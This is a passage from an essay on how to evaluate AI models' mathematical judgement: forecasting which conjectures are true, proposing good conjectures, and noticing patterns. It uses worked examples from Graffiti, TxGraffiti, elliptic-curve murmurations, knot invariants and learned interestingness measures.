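Such a test could draw on OEIS Open, which has hundreds of conjectures that models have recently settled, or on *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a larger collection in Lean with 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. Using solved problems is risky because a model may remember the answers. For open ones, a tester can record forecasts now and score them later, but the conjectures settled first will probably be the easier ones. A formal statement may also be false only because whoever formalized it forgot to exclude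 a trivial case, and a forecaster who judged the intended conjecture correctly would then lose points. *Formal Conjectures* uses AI-generated proofs and disproofs to find such mistakes.

A model might also settle a conjecture while deciding on its forecast, and the test would then measure problem solving again. To prevent this, a tester could score a model only on conjectures that it tried and failed to settle. Jenne and colleagues' experiment left a usable set. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 118 conjectures, and two stronger models then produced 22 proofs and 21 counterexamples among them. Because the set is split almost evenly between proofs and counterexamples, a model that always gave the same forecast would score about as well as chance. The set is small, though, and specialists would first have to check the solutions.

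The same scoring works for advice about which problems to pursue. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes how students at an undergraduate research programme in Duluth used AI that year. Some spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures that AI had suggested. Others gave up too quickly after AI systems rated their problems as difficult, and a few succeeded on problems that the systems had rated as unpromising. We can't tell from these examples how often the advice was good. A programme could find out by asking the model, at the start of the summer, for the probability that each student will solve each problem by the end. The students shouldn't see the forecasts until the summer is over, because a discouraged student may stop trying, which would affect the result.

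## Testing whether a model can form good conjectures

A test of whether a model can form good conjectures gives it raw material, such as a table of data, a theory or a research paper, and asks for a precise statement. The tester then tries to remove statements that are false, already known or too easy. None of these filters is fully reliable, and mathematicians may still not want to work on a statement that passes them all.

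### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

The best-known early filter comes from Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a program from the mid-1980s that used no machine learning. It looked for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs by generating formulas, checking each one against a database of graphs, and discarding any that failed on one of them. As Davila explains in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024), this left far too many formulas, because weakening a true bound gives another true bound.

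Fajtlowicz's solution was a selection rule called the Dalmatian heuristic. Take upper bounds on the independence number α, which is the size of the largest set of points with no edge between any two of them. Let n be the number of points in the graph, μ the matching number (the largest number of edges that share no endpoints) and δ the minimum degree (the smallest number of edges at any point). Two bounds hold for every connected graph with at least two points:

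α ≤ n − μ and α ≤ n − δ.

The first holds because each edge of a matching has at least one end outside the independent set. The second holds because any point in the set has at least δ neighbours, all outside it.

Suppose the program has already accepted the bounds f₁, …, fₖ. It accepts a new bound f only if f is true for every graph in the database and, for at least one graph G,

f(G) < min(f₁(G), …, fₖ(G)).

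The new bound has to be tighter than all the old ones for at least one graph. The path P₄ is four points joined in a row, and the complete graph K₄ is four points with every pair joined.

| Graph | α | n − μ | n − δ | n − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path P₄ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Complete graph K₄ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two triangles joined by an edge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The program keeps both n − μ and n − δ because the first is sharper on P₄ and the second on K₄. The bound α ≤ n − 1 is also true, but the program rejects it because it is never sharper than n − μ, since a connected graph with at least two points has an edge and so μ is at least 1. If the program had found n − 1 first, it would have accepted it and dropped it later. Neither of the bounds it keeps equals the true value of α for the joined triangles, so a better conjecture is still possible.

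Davila's own program, TxGraffiti, works from a table of a few hundred graphs collected over several years. It picks a class of graphs and a property x, then considers the lines mx + b that are at least α for every graph in the class and finds the one with the smallest total gap. Davila illustrates the data with nine small graphs, four of which are regular, meaning that every vertex has the same number of edges. Their values of (μ, α) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4). The best line is α = μ, which equals α for three of the four graphs and gives the conjecture that α ≤ μ for regular graphs.

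TxGraffiti did make this conjecture, and it is true. Suppose that every point has r edges, and let T be any group of points from an independent set. Each point in T has r edges to its neighbours, and each neighbour is on at most r of these edges, so T has at least as many neighbours as members. Hall's marriage theorem then pairs each point of the independent set with a different neighbour, which gives a matching of size α. Although the proof is short, the inequality is useful because μ is quick to compute, while nobody knows a fast way to compute α for large graphs in general.

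The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues published in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. Many of them are continued fractions, like this one:

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Stopping at the 9 already gives 3.78442, which is correct to five decimal places. The program accepts a formula if it agrees with the constant to high precision, which filters out false formulas very well. If a search compared a trillion unrelated formulas with a constant to 50 decimal places, the expected number of accidental matches would be roughly 10⁻³⁸. But the number of matching digits doesn't measure whether a formula matters.

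These programs all form conjectures from patterns in data. None forms a conjecture because of what it would imply, a motive Gangloff illustrates with Frey's curve.

### How the filters fail

A false statement can hold for a million tested examples. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) presents a conjecture about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. HypothesiX, an agent built on GPT-5, produced the conjecture.

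In every twin pair after (3, 5), the smaller prime leaves remainder 5 on division by 6 and the larger leaves remainder 1. The number of twin pairs up to x is therefore at most one more than the number of primes up to x in the smaller of these two classes. HypothesiX extended the idea from 6 to any multiple Q of 6 that has no repeated prime factor. It defined

B_Q(x) = Σ min(π(x; Q, r), π(x; Q, r + 2)),

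where π(x; Q, r) is the number of primes up to x that leave remainder r on division by Q. The sum covers every r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. HypothesiX conjectured that the number of twin pairs up to x is at most B_Q(x) + 2, for every such Q and every x ≥ 7.

Das found no exceptions for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million, and wrote that current methods fall short of proving the conjecture. It is false for Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 13. The three twin pairs up to 13 are (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). The only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide Q is 13. A term of the sum is positive only if both of its classes contain primes, so B_Q(13) = 0, and the conjecture would require 3 ≤ 2.

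The cases that Das tested are easy to prove. If neither prime in a twin pair divides Q, the pair puts one prime in each of two matching classes, so B_Q(x) is at least the number of such pairs. The only other pairs are those that contain a prime factor of Q. When Q is 30 or 210, these are (3, 5) and (5, 7), which explains the 2 in the conjecture. When Q is 2,310, there is also (11, 13). The problem depends on Q, and Das tried only two values of Q, so testing a million values of x couldn't reveal it.

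Some false statements are worth keeping. Without the word "regular", TxGraffiti's inequality α ≤ μ fails for a star with three arms, where α = 3 and μ = 1. But the star also suggests what went wrong, since its centre has three edges and its other points have one each. A true version for all connected graphs takes this imbalance into account:

δα ≤ Δμ,

where Δ is the largest number of edges at any point. For the star, both sides equal 3. Mathematicians proved this inequality along with the regular case, which follows from it because δ = Δ in a regular graph. A filter that simply deleted the false version would have deleted a good clue as well.

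Filters for novelty and difficulty have a different weakness. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) translate each candidate into Lean and run two automatic tools on it. One searches Lean's library for a theorem that settles the statement, and the other tries to prove it by routine steps. They take failure by both tools as a sign that the statement is new and non-trivial. All 20 candidates passed.

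Both tools look for a proof, and no false statement has one, so every false statement passes too. The claim that the digits of the trillionth prime add up to an even number would also pass, because it is probably not in any library, but it is of no interest whether true or false. A filter that passes 20 out of 20 candidates also doesn't help in choosing among them. Wong and colleagues do treat the tools as probes, not final judgements, and they have a language model assess significance separately.

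Stricter filters remove many conjectures. Das reports that Chuharski and colleagues had language models produce 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a much-studied kind of algebraic structure. About 420 were distinct, and a computer search found no counterexample to 40 of those. A few of the conjectures were already in the literature.

### The Birch test

Filters like these can reject bad conjectures, but mathematicians also want to recognise good ones. In *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, Yang-Hui He describes the Birch test, a set of criteria that participants drew up at a 2023 workshop in Cambridge. They named it after Bryan Birch, whose talk had inspired it. In the 1960s Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used early computers to arrive at one of the most famous conjectures in number theory.

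The discovery must be automatic, meaning that AI makes it without human intervention. It must be interpretable, meaning that it is precise enough for a mathematician to understand and indistinguishable from a human colleague's work. It must also be non-trivial enough for experts to work on it. In 2024, He judged that no AI discovery had met all three criteria. The closest was "murmurations", an unexpected oscillation in averages over elliptic curves. It failed the first criterion because people had to examine the AI's workings to extract a formula.

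Das argues that HypothesiX's work on twin primes passes. The prompt was two sentences long and asked for a simple but non-trivial inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes. The agent impressively invented the function B_Q by itself, but a person chose the topic, and the conjecture was one of 78 that the agent had produced about the distribution of primes. The conjecture is certainly precise enough to refute. Das also proved several properties of B_Q and argues that it can lead to a new sieve. This supports the third criterion better than the inequality itself does, since the inequality is easy where it is true.

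A conjecture from TxGraffiti does better. Colour some points of a graph blue. Whenever a blue point has exactly one neighbour that isn't blue, colour that neighbour blue too. The zero forcing number Z is the smallest number of starting points that eventually turns the whole graph blue. TxGraffiti conjectured that

Z ≤ α + 1

for every connected graph other than K₄ in which no point has more than three edges. (K₄ has to be left out because there Z = 3 and α = 1.) According to Davila, mathematicians have proved important special cases. Schuerger, Warnberg and Young showed that Z ≤ α + 2 for almost all graphs in which every point has exactly three edges, and found infinitely many where Z = α + 1. The full conjecture was still open in Davila's account.

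The conjecture is clearly interpretable, and experts have worked on it. It's harder to say whether it is automatic. TxGraffiti found the pattern, but Davila had spent years choosing graphs for the table, including counterexamples to earlier conjectures, and decided which properties the table should record. If all such help counted as intervention, no system could pass, because somebody always builds the system and decides what to ask it. But some help has to count, or a person could discard 77 conjectures and present the remaining one as an automatic discovery. A tester could settle this by fixing the input in advance and having the system submit a single conjecture.

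The third criterion has a similar problem. It doesn't specify how many experts must work on the conjecture or for how long, or whether the system's creator counts as one of them. On this criterion, He rejects the Ramanujan Machine's formulas as too trivial, grouping them with results that were "either already proven" or not influential enough. Yet Davila notes that later work proved and generalised many families of those formulas. Experts did work on them, so He must have been requiring more than the stated criterion. A quick proof is also a poor reason to reject a conjecture now that AI systems can prove difficult ones in hours.

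No one can apply the third criterion on the day of the test either, because experts may take years to notice a conjecture. They also notice some conjectures because of who proposed them.

### Asking language models for research problems

Language models can start from a topic or a paper instead of a table of numbers. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, used an agent to write 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One model wrote a problem and explained why it was good, another criticised it, and the first revised it. Chen and Jiang instructed the agent to write problems with deep insight, links between fields and a simple statement.

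Chen and Jiang report that, after human verification, many of the problems were unknown to experts and had "unique research value". They don't say how many, who checked them, or what literature the checkers searched. The total is also puzzling, since they describe asking for five problems in each of 200 areas, or 1,000 in all. The experiment therefore gives no success rate. Chen and Jiang also call the problems "not so exciting" and say that none is comparable to the Poincaré conjecture.

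They print two problems in full and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied either. One involves exotic spheres, which have the same overall shape as an ordinary sphere but are smooth in an incompatible way. It also involves the soul of a curved space, a compact core that determines the shape of the rest. For example, the soul of an infinite cylinder is a circle around it. The agent's problem is about certain twisted spaces built over an exotic sphere. The agent restates it, "equivalently", as whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of a larger space whose curvature is nowhere negative, and how many extra dimensions that takes.

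The second version has a simple answer. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere of dimension 7 whose curvature is nowhere negative. Attaching a straight line to every point of it, as one makes a cylinder from a circle, adds only one dimension and gives a space with that exotic sphere as its soul. Two models and at least one human check missed that the two versions aren't equivalent, though the original question about twisted spaces may still be worth asking.

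Direct comparisons are more informative than a list of successes. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave two agents the same 30 papers and asked each for one new conjecture per paper. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and could spend up to $7 per paper, with a limit of one hour. One agent could use any method, while the other had to build a graph of related theorems and record what changed from one theorem to the next, such as a weaker assumption or a wider setting.

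One of the papers was about what happens when finitely many positions are relabelled in Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take counters from two piles. The unrestricted agent proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph combined the paper's result with an older one and proposed that the same phenomenon occurs in a family of such games.

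Three AI judges compared each pair of conjectures, for 90 comparisons in total. They preferred the agent with the graph 50 times and the other agent 29 times, with 11 ties. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper once instead of treating the three judges as independent, this preference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and who didn't know which agent had produced which conjecture, preferred the agent with the graph on 8 of them. Random choices would favor that agent on 8 or more papers about 19% of the time.

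The AI judges found the conjectures from the graph more ambitious and significant but less plausible, as one would expect, because a broader claim has more ways to be false. This mix of ratings makes the overall preference hard to interpret, because none of the judges knew which conjectures were true, and a bold conjecture that is false for a boring reason is worth less than it seemed.

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that develops conjectures together with partial arguments for or against them, and tries to leave out any it can already settle. Long and colleagues gave 100 of its conjectures to QED, an automated proof system, for five hours each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. They attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other 10 to flaws such as a missing assumption.

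QED settled almost half of the conjectures in an afternoon, even though they had already passed a filter for difficulty. They were therefore easier than the filter suggested, though a conjecture that is settled quickly can still be good, as TxGraffiti's inequality for regular graphs shows. Long and colleagues also count the 11 refutations as successes, because a statement has to be precise before anyone can refute it. This is reasonable for a test of clear writing, but to test judgement, one would also want to know whether anyone learned anything from the counterexamples.

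The evidence that other people take up a program's conjectures is better for the older programs than for language models. In August 2026, *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proved three conjectures from Graffiti.pc, a successor to Graffiti that Ermelinda DeLaViña described in 2002. People have had time to find those conjectures, while most of the language models' conjectures are only months old. People do sometimes take up AI suggestions, as the students in Duluth did, but the suggestions those students pursued were unpromising, so being taken up does not prove that a conjecture is good.

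### Guessing the answer to someone else's question

Some tests use "conjecture" for the narrower skill of guessing the answer that a theorem will state. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) built ConjectureBench by removing the answers from 457 competition and textbook problems. For example, one problem originally asked for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. It now asks for the minimum number of red points, so the model has to guess the number before it can state the theorem.

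Guessing the answer to a given question is part of research, and Pólya's rules for guessing apply to it. But in such a test, someone else has chosen the question and knows that it has a neat answer, so a model could guess answers very well and still not know what to ask next.

When Sivakumar and colleagues supplied the answer, GPT-4.1 put it correctly into a formal statement on 79% of first attempts. When the model also had to find the answer, its success rate fell to 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 80% to 31%. The models got only 15 and 17 of the 457 problems right when asked for just the answer, written in Lean.

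That last result can't be taken at face value. For 114 of the problems, the answer is whether a statement is true or false, so random guessing would get about 57 right, yet neither model got any right on the first attempt. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the models often wrote definitions or lemmas instead of an answer, and their checker accepts an answer only if Lean recognises it as equal to the correct one by unfolding definitions. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the model follows the required format.

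They also found signs of contamination, since some answers used a helper function, IsMagicSquare, that appears only in the benchmark's own solutions. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the test would be worth repeating with newer models and a less strict checker.

### Recovering a hidden theorem

A tester can also hide a known theorem and ask the model to reach it from earlier material. The hidden theorem then serves as an answer key, which the task otherwise lacks. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 theorems from 12 papers. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a summary of the definitions, objects and assumptions that came before each theorem, but not the theorem or its proof.

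A second model compared each conjecture with the hidden theorem and scored it from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.93 for quality and 0.61 for agreement with the theorem. The tested model's conjectures nearly always looked sensible, but they often differed from what the paper proved. Neither score measures whether a conjecture was true. The quality score also depends partly on the hidden theorem, because the second model could see the theorem and considered each conjecture's relevance to it.

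In one case the model recovered the hidden theorem exactly. The summary had defined a relative version of a reduced Gröbner basis, a standard form for describing systems of polynomial equations, and the theorem was that such a basis exists and is unique. Anyone trained in algebra would immediately ask about existence and uniqueness after such a definition, so the match shows familiarity with how mathematicians work more than insight. The test also supplies the definitions, and finding the right ones was much of the work for Bessis's theorem about Garside categories.

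The summary may also give away too much. An audit flagged 58 of the 61 summaries for possible hints, but LaHue and colleagues kept them all after taking steps to reduce the risk. The summaries included the same model's suggested directions for generalising, and in 12 cases these nearly stated the theorem. When the model received only the list of mathematical objects, its agreement score fell to 0.46.

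Recall is the other obvious explanation for a match. Four of the papers appeared after the model's training data probably ended, and the model did about as well on them as on the others (0.63 against 0.62). This is weak evidence against recall, because the cutoff date is an outside estimate and the sample is only four papers. Models trained only on text from before a known date would provide a cleaner test.

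Long and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 recent papers, using seven older papers as the source material for each. Their system averaged 69 points out of 100, compared with 48 for a simpler method that drafted a conjecture and revised it. Their system did better on the setting (18 of 20 points) than on the main conclusion (21 of 30) or on saying where the result stops being true (6 of 15). But Long and colleagues had partly given the system the setting by choosing source papers with the hidden result in mind. Both systems could submit up to three conjectures, and only the best one counted.

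If a model's conjecture matches a theorem that was hidden from it, that is evidence that the model can take a step that people in the field considered worth taking. The evidence is stronger when the source material is broad, the model has only one attempt, and the theorem isn't the standard next question.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret. Suppose a tester in 1800 had given a model a table of primes, with the prime number theorem as the hidden answer. According to this theorem, there are about x/ln x primes up to x. The model might instead have noticed that there are usually slightly more primes up to x that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave remainder 1. Pafnuty Chebyshev pointed this out in 1853, and number theorists still study it, but the model would have scored zero because its answer didn't match the hidden one.

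A good conjecture that nobody has made would also score zero, with no later work like Chebyshev's to correct the score. Using more papers as the answer key helps only a little. *COMPOSE* (2026) scores generated claims by their similarity to real ones in about 47,000 later papers, which allows for many possible next steps but still gives higher scores to the ones people took. A system trained on such a test would learn to predict what mathematicians will do next, including their habits and fashions.

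A better use of the mismatches would be to try to prove or refute them, then mix those that aren't refuted with the hidden theorems. Specialists who didn't know which were which could then say which ones they would most like to work on. If they chose the model's conjectures about as often as the published theorems, that would be good evidence of judgement, and the model wouldn't have to guess what somebody else had already thought of. The specialists would need to be unfamiliar with the papers, and a small field may not have many such people.

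## Testing whether a model notices phenomena worth explaining

Before anyone can state a conjecture, someone has to notice something to explain, as John McKay did with the two numbers that led to moonshine.

Chebyshev's observation about primes shows why noticing and conjecturing need separate tests. Up to any point below 26,861, at least as many odd primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 as leave remainder 1. A model shown a table of these primes might conjecture that this always holds. The conjecture would be false, because remainder 1 takes the lead at 26,861, but the model would have noticed a real pattern, since remainder 3 is ahead most of the time. A test of conjecturing would mark the answer false, while a test of noticing should give it most of the credit.

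### How people found the murmurations

Yang-Hui He thought the murmurations of elliptic curves came closest to passing the Birch test. They are a good case to study because the people involved have described who noticed what.

An elliptic curve has a cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. This one has infinitely many solutions in fractions, and its rank, which measures the size of the set of such solutions, is 1. A curve with finitely many has rank 0. Nobody has a method that provably finds the rank of every curve, but it is easy to count solutions modulo a prime p, where only remainders on division by p matter. Modulo 11 there are 121 pairs (x, y), and 16 of them solve the equation above. Number theorists record the count as

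aₚ = p − (number of solutions modulo p),

so here a₁₁ = −5. They expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and therefore lower values of aₚ.

In August 2020 Yang-Hui He gave a pessimistic talk about using machine learning in number theory. "I was not even using the right things to look at this," he later told Quanta Magazine (*Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight*, 2024). Thomas Oliver, who was in the audience, and Kyu-Hwan Lee suggested using the aₚ, which worked almost at once. A simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the aₚ could tell rank 0 from rank 1 about 96% of the time. Several experts pointed out that it might only be detecting whether the rank was even or odd, which another known quantity reveals. But it also separated rank 0 from rank 2, both of which are even, with 99.6% accuracy.

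Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifier worked so well. Pozdnyakov grouped curves by conductor, a number that summarises the primes at which a curve behaves badly. *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, after removing curves that share all their aₚ. For each of the first 1,000 primes, the team averaged aₚ separately over the rank 0 and rank 1 curves. The averages formed two waves that roughly mirrored each other.

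The waves are visible even in the 446 curves with conductors between 200 and 400, for which He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give the averages:

| Prime | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

At the primes 13 and 97 the curves of odd rank have more solutions, as expected, but at 53 they have fewer. The waves also keep their shape when the conductors change. The curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000 are different from those with conductors from 20,000 to 40,000, but their waves peak and cross zero at the same places once one rescales the primes to match.

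Pozdnyakov found a way to plot the data that made the pattern visible, but he didn't realise what he had. "At first I just felt happy that I'd completed the assignment," he told Quanta. Lee, who knew what number theorists would have expected, immediately recognised that the pattern was surprising. Making a pattern visible and noticing that it is surprising are different skills, and a model could have either one without the other.

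Machine learning contributed less to the discovery of murmurations than headlines crediting AI suggest. The team learned from the classifier's success that the aₚ contained usable information about rank, which gave them a reason to look for it. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum that varies most across the data, came closer to the discovery. On 8,600 curves from the narrow conductor range, its weights traced a smooth, decaying wave, although it was given no information about ranks. People had chosen the narrow range, which brought out the wave. On a broader mixture of curves, most of the weight fell on the first hundred or so primes.

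More sophisticated methods were not obviously better. According to He and colleagues, two of them detected murmurations, but their output was mostly about Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to predict rank. A system that reported only the strongest signal would have rediscovered those sums.

The team was also lucky that the database it used sorted curves by conductor. Andrew Sutherland, one of the database's editors, told Quanta that the waves would have vanished under a different ordering. It also helped that Pozdnyakov was too inexperienced to rescale aₚ, as an expert normally would have because its possible range grows like √p. In *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, which uses a larger data set, Wachs (2026) finds that the rank-0 wave swings between about 3.4 and −3.9. Near p = 8,000, dividing by the usual 2√p would have reduced those swings to about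 0.02.

### What the knot study automated

The machine did more of the noticing in the 2021 study of knots, Gangloff's example of a link between distant fields. In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) looked for new relations among the many numbers that topologists attach to knots. One of these, the signature, is a whole number connected to four-dimensional spaces. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around a knot. Nobody had a reason to expect that one kind would determine the other.

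In Chen and Jiang's account, the DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The researchers then found that its predictions depended most on three of these measurements, all describing the thin tube that surrounds the knot. A second network, trained on only those three, could still predict the signature.

People then worked out the relation. If you start on a loop around the tube and walk away from it at right angles, along the knot, you will usually have drifted some way around the tube by the time you return to the loop. The team named a measure of this drift the natural slope, and it is close to twice the signature. The knot 12a52, for example, has signature −8 and natural slope −18.6.

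The natural guess was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most some constant times the volume. This is false. By repeatedly twisting three strands of a knot, Davies and colleagues produced knots that break the bound for any constant. They proved instead that

|2σ − slope| < c · vol / inj³,

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, c is a constant, and inj measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. Here again people had noticed a real relation before they could state it correctly.

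The method works well when a successful prediction is itself surprising, as it was for knots. For elliptic curves, mathematicians already expected the aₚ to carry information about rank, because the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture implies it. The surprise was the shape of the averages, which can't be inferred from a high accuracy score. In both studies, people chose which quantities to compare.

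### Patterns that aren't there

A model that reports every regularity it finds will report many coincidences. In 1988 the number theorist Richard Guy called the reason the strong law of small numbers. There are so few small numbers, and mathematicians use them for so many purposes, that unrelated patterns are bound to agree in the first few cases.

His best-known kind of example counts the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on it, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at the same place. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31.

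To see why, add the lines one at a time. Each new line creates one region, plus one for every existing line that it crosses. There are C(n, 2) lines, one for each pair of points, and C(n, 4) crossings, one for each set of four points. The number of regions is therefore

R(n) = 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4).

This equals the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle. Up to n = 5, those entries cover the whole row, which adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. At n = 6, the row has a sixth entry, a 1, which the sum leaves out. At n = 10, the formula gives 256, again a power of two, but the doubling rule predicts 512.

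More data quickly exposes this kind of mistake, but it doesn't help with patterns that somebody built into the data. An early version of Wachs's paper claimed that one invariant, the order of a curve's Tate–Shafarevich group, carries information about the aₚ that no other standard invariant captures. In October 2026 Wachs withdrew the claim as it applies to the other invariants taken together. Adding more curves would not have exposed the mistake, because for rank-0 curves the tables define this order by a formula in four of those invariants. The order therefore can't contain any information that the four together lack.

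Babei and colleagues, whom Wachs quotes, trained a classifier on the logarithms of such invariants and got perfect results. They pointed out that this was not evidence for the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, because the values in the relevant column of the database came from the conjecture's formula.

### What a fair test would need

A tester could give a model many tables of mathematical data, without asking a question about them, and let it report at most one pattern per table. Some tables would contain planted regularities, so that the tester knows the answer. Others would contain real regularities that mathematicians have found but not published. The rest would be decoys: coincidences that fail on further data, relations that hold by definition, patterns already in textbooks, and tables with no apparent pattern.

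For that last group, real mathematics offers better material than random numbers. *Congruent number curves*, which have the form y² = x³ − D²x, are one possibility. *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves* (2025) describes the same averaging for the rank-0 members of this family, and no nice pattern appeared. A model that reported murmurations there would probably be repeating what it had read. (It might also have found something that people missed, so someone would have to check.)

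False alarms must cost something. Suppose that 10 of 100 tables contain a real pattern. A model that reports one in every table finds all 10, along with 90 false ones. A more careful model reports 12 patterns, of which 8 are real. If a real pattern earns 1 point and a false alarm loses half a point, the first model scores −35 and the second scores 6. In general, if a false alarm costs c points, a report with probability p of being right has an expected score of

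p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only when p > c/(1 + c). For c = ½, the model should speak up when it is more than one-third sure. Raising c would favour cautious models, and mathematicians might not want that. Most of their own hunches fail too.

The tester can't rely on statistical significance to separate real patterns from accidents. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs, and if one unrelated pair in a thousand looks related by chance, about five will. A stricter threshold removes those but still lets through real but tiny relations. In one of Wachs's comparisons, the correlation between aₚ and another quantity is at most 0.023 in absolute value, but with millions of data points it is up to 63 standard errors from zero.

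Planted patterns test only whether a model is good at statistics, but Lee was surprised because he knew number theory. To test for surprise that depends on mathematical knowledge, the tester could ask the model to predict what a plot will look like before showing it. If the model predicts a steady gap between odd and even ranks, is shown two crossing waves and flags the discrepancy, it has done roughly what Lee did. The tester could use the decoys to detect a model that labels every plot surprising.

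How the tester arranges the data also matters. The tester could present the same curves in random order, then with a column for the conductor, then sorted into narrow conductor ranges, and finally as a finished plot. The model's score would be the least help it needs to notice the wave. Murmurations are now too famous for this test, since any current model has them in its training data. Wachs's October paper describes a newer pattern. For q = 3, 5, 7 and 11, the way aₚ varies together with a_q across rank-0 curves has nearly the shape of the murmuration wave, rescaled by a factor close to q. The paper can't be in the training data of a model whose training ended before October.

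First Proof, FrontierMath and ConjectureBench cannot replace such a test, because each starts from a question someone has already chosen to ask.

### Formulas for interest

Even a model that never raised a false alarm could spend its time on true but boring patterns. Researchers have been trying to write down what makes mathematics interesting since the 1970s, mostly because their programs otherwise drowned in output. In 2000, Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compared five such programs and found six kinds of measure:

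| Measure | What it favours | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical plausibility | Statements that fit the available data | AM, a program from 1976, could change "all primes are odd" to "all primes except 2 are odd" |
| Novelty | Ideas that don't repeat or follow easily from earlier ones | HR, a program from 1997, prefers concepts that sort its examples in an unusual way |
| Surprisingness | Links between ideas with little in common | HR counts the concepts that went into one side of a statement but not the other |
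| Applicability | Ideas that cover a reasonable share of the examples | GT, a graph theory program, drops properties that hardly any graph has |
| Comprehensibility | Ideas that take few steps to build | HR prefers short constructions |
| Utility | Ideas that serve a purpose set by the user | Graffiti looks for bounds on quantities that are slow to compute |

These measures can produce mathematics that people want. HR found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the OEIS, and some theorems about them. One says that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. (The divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are five of them.)

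But the measures don't determine which concepts are interesting. Colton and colleagues note that one program could rate the concept of an even prime as dull because it has only one example, while another could rate it as interesting for the same reason. AM had 43 rules for judging how interesting a concept was, and 33 of them based the rating on the interest already assigned to something else, such as a related concept. Much of that interest originally came from the user, who could mark a concept as worth pursuing by naming it. AM's rediscovery of prime numbers is therefore weaker evidence of its own taste than it first seems.

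Colton and colleagues regard all such measures as predictions, because a program has to score an idea as soon as it appears, while how interesting the idea is may become clear only much later. They suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had been easier to prove.

### A reward for rediscovery

A more recent approach lets a program learn what is interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment for this that treats mathematics as a game with states, actions and rewards.

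The state is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems the program has so far, with links that record which ones it used to make which others. An action adds something to the network. Nine rules make new definitions out of old ones, four make conjectures, and two further actions call a theorem prover to prove or disprove a conjecture. For example, the program can start from the relation x × z = y and apply the rule "there exists a z" to get the concept "x divides y". Another rule counts the numbers that satisfy a condition, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be 2 then gives the primes.

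The program earns 1 point when it creates something on a list made by people, and 0 otherwise. The number theory list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from very simple facts to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 entries about a number system with 27 elements.

Points are rare, so the program needs guidance on what to build next. An interestingness measure, a short piece of Python code, scores each new item, and the program favors items with high scores. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried several of HR's measures and also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, evolve new ones. The model wrote variations on the code, the search kept the best-scoring versions, and the process repeated. They did this with FunSearch, which only evolves the code, and with EvoAbstract, which also collects useful pieces of it for reuse. The table gives the average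 number of listed items the program reached in a one-minute run. The figures for evolved measures come from the best measure in each of four searches.

| Measure | Number theory, from zero and "add one" | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | System with 27 elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
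| Best of 64 written directly by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
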